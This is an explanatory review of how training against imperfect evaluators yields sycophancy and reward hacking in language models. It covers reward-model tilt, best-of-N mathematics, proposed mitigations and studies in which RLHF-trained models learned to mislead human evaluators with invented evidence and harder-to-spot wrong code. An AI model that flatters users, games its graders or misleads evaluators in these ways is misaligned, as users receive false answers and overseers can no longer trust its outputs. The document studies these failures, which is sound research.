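# Pleasing the evaluator versus being correct in systems trained by optimisation

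## What is the difference between pleasing an evaluator and being correct?

Many machine-learning systems, including the language models behind chatbots, learn by optimisation. A procedure tries out behaviour, scores it, and changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a person, another model, software tests or the system's own confidence, and any of these can be wrong. Where the scorer is wrong, the behaviour that scores best differs from the correct behaviour, and optimisation trains the system towards the one that scores best.

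Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987 and asks for a few lines about that year for a speech. One answer points out that the Wall fell in 1989 and offers lines for that year. Another compliments the user on the subject and supplies warm lines about 1987. A rater picks the second, perhaps because they have forgotten the date, or because they remember it but find the correction stiff. Either way, the training procedure receives the same record that the second answer was better.

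The *policy* is the trained system, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to an input. The *evaluator* is whatever scores the responses, in this case the rater; an automatic evaluator is also called a grader. The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises. The *true objective* is what the designers want, here the right date. A response is *correct* if it meets the true objective when someone checks it independently of the training signal.

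Real users show a preference similar to the rater's. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one assistant that differed only in their standing instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer on a factual benchmark, the version told to put accuracy first scored 81.9%, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the version told to agree 8.7%. About 400 people then each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get comments on emails they had written. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, but rated the openly agreeable versions no higher than the version without special instructions. The ratings and accuracy figures come from different tasks, and the instructions changed the assistant's manner as well as its accuracy, so the study does not isolate the effect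 of a single correction on users' ratings.

### The score as truth plus error

For any response to any prompt, one can write

proxy reward = true objective + evaluator error

The error is what the evaluator awards minus what the designers want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) calls this difference the discrepancy.

If a correct answer is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the evaluator gives the correction 0.6 and the warm agreement 0.7, its errors are −0.4 and +0.7. The training algorithm receives only the scores, each of which is the sum of the answer's true value and the evaluator's error. It would receive the same scores, and change the policy in the same way, if the evaluator made no errors and the warm agreement really were slightly better. Collecting more scores from the same evaluator doesn't help, because each one combines value and error in the same way.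 Separating the two requires a source of information other than the score, such as an encyclopedia.

Many evaluator errors do no harm. The simplest case, given in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), is an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of policies that errors in scoring responses the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect. Some errors even speed up learning. For example, scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep the policy from getting stuck on it. The error in the Berlin case is harmful because it ranks a likely answer above a better one that is also likely.

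### Where the scores come from

The best-known source of reward is human comparison, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between answers and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. In the usual formula, the gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. This chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one point. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm samples answers from the language model being trained (the policy), scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters therefore never see most of the answers that shape the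 policy.

If raters tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the reward model will learn to score agreement highly. How strongly real preference data have this effect is less clear than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that, in three public collections of human preferences, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest margins in favour of agreement were often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

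A *verifiable reward* replaces the reward model with a check against something outside the model, such as an answer key, the result of running a program, or a proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how such checks fail. When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2". Test suites for programs more often pass incorrect code, because no suite covers every requirement. In one audit, an automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

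*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes between verifiable rewards and reward models. If a verifiable reward favours agreement with a false claim, somebody specified the check badly. A reward model with the same bias may predict what people prefer without error, which is its job, and still be a very inaccurate measure of truth.

AI judges are language models that read a response, often alongside a marking scheme, and return a score. They are cheap and can mark work that no answer key covers, but they tend to be too lenient. On one set of mathematics problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers. A rule-based checker passed none of them but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Researchers have also got AI judges to approve a response that was only a single colon.

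The last source is the learner itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these *self-generated rewards* into two families. One rewards the model for confidence, measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own words. The other samples many answers to the same question and rewards those that match the most common one. Both rest on the assumption that confidence or agreement goes with correctness. In the second family, a wrong answer therefore earns full reward if it is the most common one. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of the problems in a standard mathematics set and 73% of those in a harder competition set.

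The pattern of an evaluator's errors matters more for training than their number. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it occurs regardless of what the response looks like, and systematic if some feature of the response triggers it, such as a particular opening word or layout. Training can teach a policy to produce that feature and so collect the undeserved reward.

### Two ways of applying pressure

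*Optimisation pressure* means how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring responses. In RLHF the pressure usually comes with a brake. Training looks for the policy that maximises

average proxy reward − (1/β) × KL distance from the starting policy

The KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how differently two policies spread their probability over responses, and is zero when they are identical. A small β makes every departure from the starting policy expensive. A large β lets the policy chase reward at almost any distance. (Many papers attach β to the penalty instead, so that a large β there means *less* pressure.)

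*Best-of-N* selection optimises the output without changing the policy. It draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them and returns the highest scorer, so a larger N means more optimisation pressure. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further in KL distance than best-of-N does. The distance for best-of-N can't exceed log N − (N−1)/N, which is about 3.6 for a hundred draws.

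A short distance can still be enough to do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a draw | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly and gives its top score to the rare bad one. With a single draw, the average true acceptability is 0.74. Best-of-four raises it to 0.84, because the choice is usually between answers 1 and 2. With a hundred draws, answer 3 turns up in 87% of the batches and wins every time it does, and the average falls to 0.47. Training with a penalty behaves differently on the same numbers. Shifting probability from answer 1 to answer 3 gains only 0.02 points of reward, so the penalty holds the policy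 near answer 1 until β becomes very large. Best-of-N responds to the order of the scores, penalised training also to the size of the gaps. (The general mathematics of how pressure enlarges an evaluator's bias needs a treatment of its own.)

### Sycophancy, reward hacking and reward-seeking

People often use these three words for one problem. They name different kinds of thing, and each can occur without the other two.

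*Sycophancy* is output that agrees with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is false. For example, Naveed and Fain instructed one version of the assistant to agree, and it gave way to wrong answers because of that instruction. Doing so raised no score, and the set-up did not require the model to think about a grader.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward while failing the true objective. The standard example is an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and found that it could collect more points by circling and crashing into targets than by finishing the race. The agent had no user to flatter and no notion of being scored. Wahi reports a more recent case from a working system. An automatic revision of a model's prompt raised the share of its explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the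 judge favoured, but the system's precision at finding defects, the actual goal, did not change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking*, a disposition, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. For example, a model might work out that its grader checks dates against an encyclopedia, and correct a user's date to 1989 only for that reason. Its answer is neither sycophantic nor a hack. A model that was trying to give the correct date would have written exactly the same answer, so measuring the disposition requires experiments in which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the designers want.

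In the Berlin case, the warm answer is sycophantic and its high score is a hack. Whether the policy that produced the answer is reward-seeking depends on how it got there, which we can't determine from one transcript.

### Goodhart's law and lost information

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The popular version, as Lambert quotes it, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the proxy compression hypothesis to explain why this happens in trained models. People want many things from an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, and an evaluator reduces them to one number. Very different responses can then get the same score. For example, a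 checker that examines only the last line may score a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. Optimisation pushes the model toward whichever is easier to produce. When developers also update the evaluator in response to the model, the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. The hypothesis is a way of organising known cases more than a law, and Wahi points out that compression alone does not show there is a problem, since a single number can rank the answers to a particular task perfectly well. Harm requires both lost or distorted information and an optimiser able to reach the responses where the loss matters.

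### When pleasing and correctness coincide

Much of the time the evaluator is right, so there is no conflict. If a user says the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a warm yes is both pleasing and correct. Lambert notes that training on preferences alone improves models even at mathematics and programming, where approval might seem a poor guide.

For approval to lead to correctness, the evaluator only has to rank correctly the responses that the policy produces on the prompts it receives. A rater who knows the date and values the correction meets that condition for the Berlin question, even if the rater is wrong about other things. But training changes the policy, and therefore changes which responses the evaluator has to rank. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without an answer key that caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

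## How does optimisation enlarge an evaluator's bias?

An evaluator with a slight preference for agreement can produce a policy that agrees most of the time. Shapira and colleagues work out how this happens under the penalised objective of RLHF, which trades proxy reward against KL distance from the starting policy. For each prompt, one policy does best on that objective, and it has a simple form:

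new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Practical algorithms only approximate this ideal policy, so the formula shows which way training pushes and how far it would go if it ran to completion.

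### A worked example

Take again the user who believes the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. Suppose that 20% of the starting policy's answers accept the date and the reward model scores each of them 1.0, while the other 80% correct it and score 0.5. The odds of agreement start at 1 to 4. Z is the same for both kinds of answer and cancels out, so training multiplies those odds by exp(β × 0.5). At β = 2 the multiplier is e, about 2.7, and agreement rises to about 40%. At β = 6 the multiplier is about 20, and agreement rises to about 83%. The reward gap is half a point in both cases, so the extra agreement at β = 6 comes only from stronger optimisation pressure.

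The general result covers any behaviour that one can measure in an answer. Call exp(β × reward) the answer's weight. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have above-average weight under the starting policy. In the example at β = 2, an agreeing answer weighs 7.39, a correcting one 2.72, and the average over all answers is 3.65. Agreeing answers weigh about twice the average, so their share doubles. In statistical terms, the behaviour has to covary with exp(β × reward):

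change in the behaviour's frequency = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

For this to happen, the policy only has to produce both kinds of answer some of the time. It does not need to represent a user or a rater.

When pressure is weak, the exponential is nearly linear, and the condition for agreement to rise is simply that agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones on questions where the user is wrong. The difference between those two averages is the *reward tilt*, which is 0.5 in the example. Shapira and colleagues also show that, at any level of pressure, a small increase in β raises agreement if agreement and reward covary positively under the current policy. A tilt measured on the starting policy's answers therefore reliably predicts the first step, but later steps depend on the answers the policy is producing by then.

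The corresponding theorem for best-of-N selection is exact and doesn't assume idealised training. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N × qᴺ⁻¹, where q is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than it does. With 16 draws, a top-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely and a median one about 2,000 times less likely. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. If 20% of the policy's answers agree, the share of selected answers that agree is therefore 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. These figures are the same whether agreeing answers outscore correcting ones by 0.01 or by 0.5.

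### When the effect vanishes or changes sign

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting frequency. This product is largest when p is one half and almost zero when p is close to zero or one. If earlier training has left the starting policy accepting 1987 only once in a thousand answers, then with the same scores as before, agreement reaches only about 2% at β = 6 and 1.6% with best-of-16. Knowledge from earlier training thus gives a policy some protection against a biased reward, but at β = 20 the same policy would agree 96% of the time.

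Rare, very high scores can reverse the direction in which optimisation shifts answers. The exponential gives these scores more weight as β grows, so a few exceptional answers can outweigh their group's low average. The table follows a construction of Shapira and colleagues, with illustrative numbers. In the second column, agreeing answers always score 1, while correcting answers usually score 0 but score 3 one time in ten. The third column swaps the two groups.

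| Pressure | Agreement always 1.0, correction always 0.5 | Rare top scores for correction | Rare top scores for agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 24% | 23% | 17% |
| β = 2 | 40% | 4% | 58% |

The last column is the worrying one for a developer. The reward model scores corrections higher on average, and agreement falls in a short training run, as those scores suggest. But a longer run with the same reward model then nearly triples agreement. Average scores are enough to predict the effect of light optimisation, but predicting the effect of heavy optimisation requires looking at the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

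### Where the tilt comes from

Optimisation enlarges a tilt that the reward already has, and the reward model can learn that tilt from raters' comparisons. Only mixed pairs, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, show which kind raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues define the mixed-pair bias as the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. If raters' choices fit the usual formula, in which the gap between two answers' scores determines the chance that each is preferred, a perfectly trained reward model has a tilt equal to this bias. The tilt of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters who pick the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 6, that preference is enough to raise the policy's rate of agreement from 20% to 83%.

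A reward model can score agreement lower on average than correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeing answers to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of mixed pairs. But to account for the near-certain losses, the reward model must give the absurd answers extremely low scores, which pull the average for agreement just below the average for correction (a tilt of −0.09). The tilt therefore depends as much on how strongly raters reject the worst flattery as on how often they accept the ordinary kind.

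Bias and tilt are less closely linked when no single set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, for example because the raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the mixed-pair bias is +0.32 but the fitted reward model has a tilt of −0.07. They prove that the tilt must be positive if the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. This condition is fairly demanding. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, the bias has to exceed 0.33 for the theorem to guarantee a positive tilt.

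As in the Berlin case, raters may favour agreement with a false claim because the correction seems stiff or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings from people who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from independent raters, because these people share any misconception in the prompt.

Nobody seems to have tested this conjecture directly, but some figures in *From Preference Data to Personalization* are relevant. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, the preferred answer to moral and interpersonal claims that the graders judged invalid was more often the more validating one, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in a collection where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in one that sampled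 annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. This is the order the conjecture predicts, but the three collections also differ in their models, topics and instructions. Across all claims, the crowdworkers showed a slightly larger margin than the Chatbot Arena voters.

The same study suggests that a reward model could also become biased towards agreeing with users when raters judge well. On valid factual claims, raters in two of the three collections rightly preferred the more validating answer, by about 14 points. A reward model trained on many such cases may learn that agreement is good in general, and reward it even when the user is wrong.

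### How common is a tilt in practice?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. They added a user's mistaken view to trivia and common-misconception questions. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged a correct answer the model had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

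They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N to ordinary answers from a different model, which had no instructions to agree or correct. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. This test matters because, as they acknowledge, the instructions to support the user in the original measurement may also have produced a warmer or more confident style, and the reward models may have been scoring that style. Whatever the reward models were responding to, the tilt still predicted the change in sycophancy when the answers were written without those instructions.

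When the user is wrong, optimising against a reward model makes a policy more truthful on 60–70% of prompts. On the remaining 30–40%, the reward model favours flattery.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds similar failures even when it considers only questions where the reward model favoured the right answer in the absence of a user opinion, and so had the relevant information. Once a user suggested a wrong answer, every reward model tested favoured that answer more than 24% of the time, and the worst did so 63% of the time.

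*From Preference Data to Personalization* tests this more directly by changing the evaluator, in this case an AI judge, and measuring the effect on the policy. The study searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. It then trained a small Llama model against marking schemes that emphasised these values, and against matching schemes that played them down. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher under the schemes that emphasised them. The covariance result predicts this direction, but the effect is small, especially since the values were chosen to produce it. Values drawn at random sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

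### How much of real models' sycophancy does this explain?

Optimisation may enlarge an evaluator's bias less than people usually suppose. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three families of open models through each stage of training and ran three sycophancy tests at every stage. The models were already highly sycophantic after instruction tuning, before any preference training, with scores at least 92% as high as those after the preference stage. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and left it level or lowered it in the other five.

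The covariance result is compatible with these figures. If the tilt is positive on some questions and negative on others, the average over a benchmark can move either way, and a model that already agrees with 92% of users' opinions has little room to agree more. But the theory only explains how preference training changes a model's existing rate of agreement, and in these models most of that rate came from earlier stages of training. Yang and colleagues suspect it came from the example conversations used for instruction tuning, which made up far more of the training data than the preference comparisons did.

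*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled at the preference stage, whereas Yang and colleagues found rises of only two to four points. That stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that many tests count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. This count depends on both how far the objection shifts the model's belief and how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. Later training changes the firmness far more than the shift, so a model could look more or less sycophantic after training even if users influence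 its beliefs about as much as before.

### The smallest correction

If the reward has a tilt, a natural remedy is to subtract it. Shapira and colleagues ask for the policy that stays as close as possible to the normal result of RLHF, measured by KL distance, without agreeing with false claims more often than the starting policy did. They prove that exactly one policy satisfies this, and that training produces it if one deducts a fixed penalty from every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false claim:

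penalty = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

When the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the worked example, the penalty equals the tilt, 0.5, at every β. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, and agreement stays at 20%. In the table's last column, the penalty varies with β. It is zero at β = 0.5, where training reduces agreement anyway, and 0.86 at β = 2. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation in practice, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average.

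The penalty only stops preference training from adding sycophancy, so it would leave most sycophancy in place if Yang and colleagues are right that most of it exists before that training. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which deducting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The harder problem is detecting automatically whether each answer the policy produces during training agrees with the user. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. The detector will make mistakes, so the corrected reward is a new proxy with its own errors.

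Suppose the detector in the example misses one agreeing answer in ten. At the start, 18% of all answers are agreement that it catches and 2% are agreement that it misses. The missed answers keep their full score of 1.0, while everything else now scores 0.5. At β = 6, missed agreement grows from 2% to 29% of all answers and caught agreement shrinks from 18% to 13%, so total agreement rises from 20% to 42%. A developer who monitored training with this detector would see sycophancy fall by more than a quarter when it had doubled.

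There is some evidence that such problems arise with real graders. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward based on a written marking scheme, with a sycophancy penalty that developers can adjust. Even a large penalty could favour the more sycophantic of two answers when the grader had given that answer the lower sycophancy score. *One Bias After Another* describes an attempt to remove the preference for agreement from inside reward models. The correction could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses, apparently because the models represent agreement together with features that do indicate quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimisation pressure onto others. For example, a policy that can no longer raise its reward by agreeing might do so by sounding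 more certain, since reward models also tend to score confident wording highly.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pressure, What Pressure?* that a single score does not distinguish between two faults. A model may drop a correct answer because a user pressures it, or it may ignore the evidence in front of it. Penalising the model for changing its answer would correct the first fault but encourage the second, so they reward resisting pressure and following evidence separately.

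Their training data consist of questions with two opposed passages of evidence. The model first answers with each passage and no pressure. It then answers again while a user with some claimed authority, at one of three levels, insists on the view that the first passage supports. The hardest case combines that pressure with the second passage, because the model has to resist the user and follow the evidence at once. The reward has five parts:

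- resistance to pressure, which is high if the answer doesn't contradict the one the model gave to the same evidence without pressure
- fidelity to the evidence, which is high if the unpressured answer implies the new one
- consistency of position, which requires the model to actually adopt the view that the second passage supports
- a penalty for hedging and for endorsing the user's view
- factual correctness, for mathematics and physics only

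A small language model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another computes most of these scores.

After training, the models were less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion on an outside test. Across five models, the rate fell by about 16 percentage points, from 69–80% to 53–64%, so they still followed the wrong suggestion more than half the time. This is the most convincing result, because the training data contained no prompts of that form and the test doesn't use the same scoring model as the reward. On a separate benchmark of social sycophancy, the models validated users less and gave more direct advice, but they accepted flawed premises and sided with users on moral questions as often as before.

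The gains are smaller on the paper's own measures, partly because scores were already high. The share of answers that kept their position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion. For Llama 3.1, factual consistency fell very slightly. Removing one part of the reward at a time mostly damaged the behaviour that part was meant to control. Without the agreement penalty, for instance, the score for empty agreement rose from 0 to 0.29, while the other measures hardly changed.

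Unlike the single penalty, this method needs no list of prompts on which the user is wrong, because it compares the model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure. But if the model makes a mistake without pressure, most of the reward will train it to make the same mistake under pressure. Splitting a reward also doesn't stop the policy from finding unintended ways to score. Without a minimum length, training drifted towards short, non-committal answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. Preventing this required an added round of ordinary fine-tuning and a strong KL penalty.

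### Why quality rises and then falls

The covariance result applies to an answer's true quality as well as to agreement, and it explains a well-known pattern. As optimisation pressure grows, the proxy reward keeps rising, but true quality improves only while better answers tend to score higher among those the policy currently produces. Quality peaks when that correlation disappears and falls once it turns negative.

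Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so a large reward model played the part of the humans and defined true quality. Its choices served as training data for smaller reward models, and the researchers then optimised against these. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the results:

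best-of-N: true quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true quality = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly it then declines. Under best-of-N, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline, and a larger policy did not hasten it. In their reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier.

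The simplest kind of error can't make true quality decline as proxy reward rises. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. If the two vary equally, half of every point gained in proxy reward is a real gain, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. It falls only if errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers, either because extreme errors are common or because some feature of the answers systematically earns undeserved reward.

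Later work shows that the rise and fall is one of several possible courses. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-N, true quality changes direction at most once as the number of draws increases. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This makes the best number of draws easy to calculate, and they provide an algorithm for it. The algorithm needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, so it is only as good as the independent check that supplies them.

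A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have followed the last of these courses, though under reinforcement learning. Between training steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger test set, it got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The KL distance at step 45 was only about 0.007, but Gao and colleagues had warned that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

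How far is it safe to optimise, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, K the permitted KL distance, M the number of comparisons, and p the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation can't bring further gains and may do harm. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in the role of the humans, peak quality followed the predicted curve closely over that range, even when a third of the preference labels were flipped at random.

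Random flips in raters' labels are easy to deal with because they average out. The law of Aouad and colleagues concerns what a reward model fails to learn from limited data, whereas Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and still find a bias, which comes from the raters' own preferences. A common check for over-optimisation detects only the errors caused by limited data. In an experiment Lambert describes, researchers split preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model no longer appeared on the other. But the same raters had supplied both halves, so if they had favoured agreement with mistaken users, both reward models would have scored the growing sycophancy as an improvement.

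## Do systems trained on approval become more convincing without becoming more accurate?

Raters sometimes prefer an answer because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Training on their choices could then make answers more persuasive without fixing their mistakes. The first real measurements came from a 2023 study of what raters and a reward model prefer, and a 2024 study of how well people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

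### What raters and a reward model preferred in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five tended to give warmer comments on a text if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and switched to a wrong one. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 admitted to mistakes it hadn't made. Even a hesitant wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

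Human feedback had shaped all five assistants, so the researchers examined a sample of such feedback. They had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had chosen. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a full reward model trained on the same data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports a similarly weak preference for agreement.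 In 18,060 comparisons from the same dataset, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed a clearer weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they sampled 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree convincingly and kept the one that another reward model scored highest. The Claude 2 reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answers still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects how little a bare correction offers. Both figures apply to unusually persuasive falsehoods.

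Stronger optimisation did not increase every form of sycophancy. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selected answers were less likely to adopt users' wrong beliefs or repeat their mistakes about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the poem mistakes became more common, and so did feedback slanted towards the user's taste. The reward model may have favoured sycophancy on some prompts and penalised it on others, which could explain this. Sycophancy was already present when the reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have been its only source. But Sharma and colleagues point out that training with a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it, and sycophancy remained after training with this one.

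### Judging answers before and after RLHF

Sharma and colleagues had to instruct a model to write persuasive falsehoods. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would produce such falsehoods without that instruction.

The experiment had two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the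 model before or after RLHF.

For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on general votes in Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot had shown that people typically check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The results of these tests matched individual evaluators' judgements almost as closely as the evaluators' judgements matched each other.

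| Training | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it does not depend on which problems each version solved. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

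The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people did not account for the result.

RLHF made the errors harder to find. Before it, the model might begin its argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator cited an answer's made-up economic statistics as the reason for accepting it. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators look for first. They could also pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, although training had used different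 tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the one written before. The evaluator accepted the worse program but easily found the fault in the better one.

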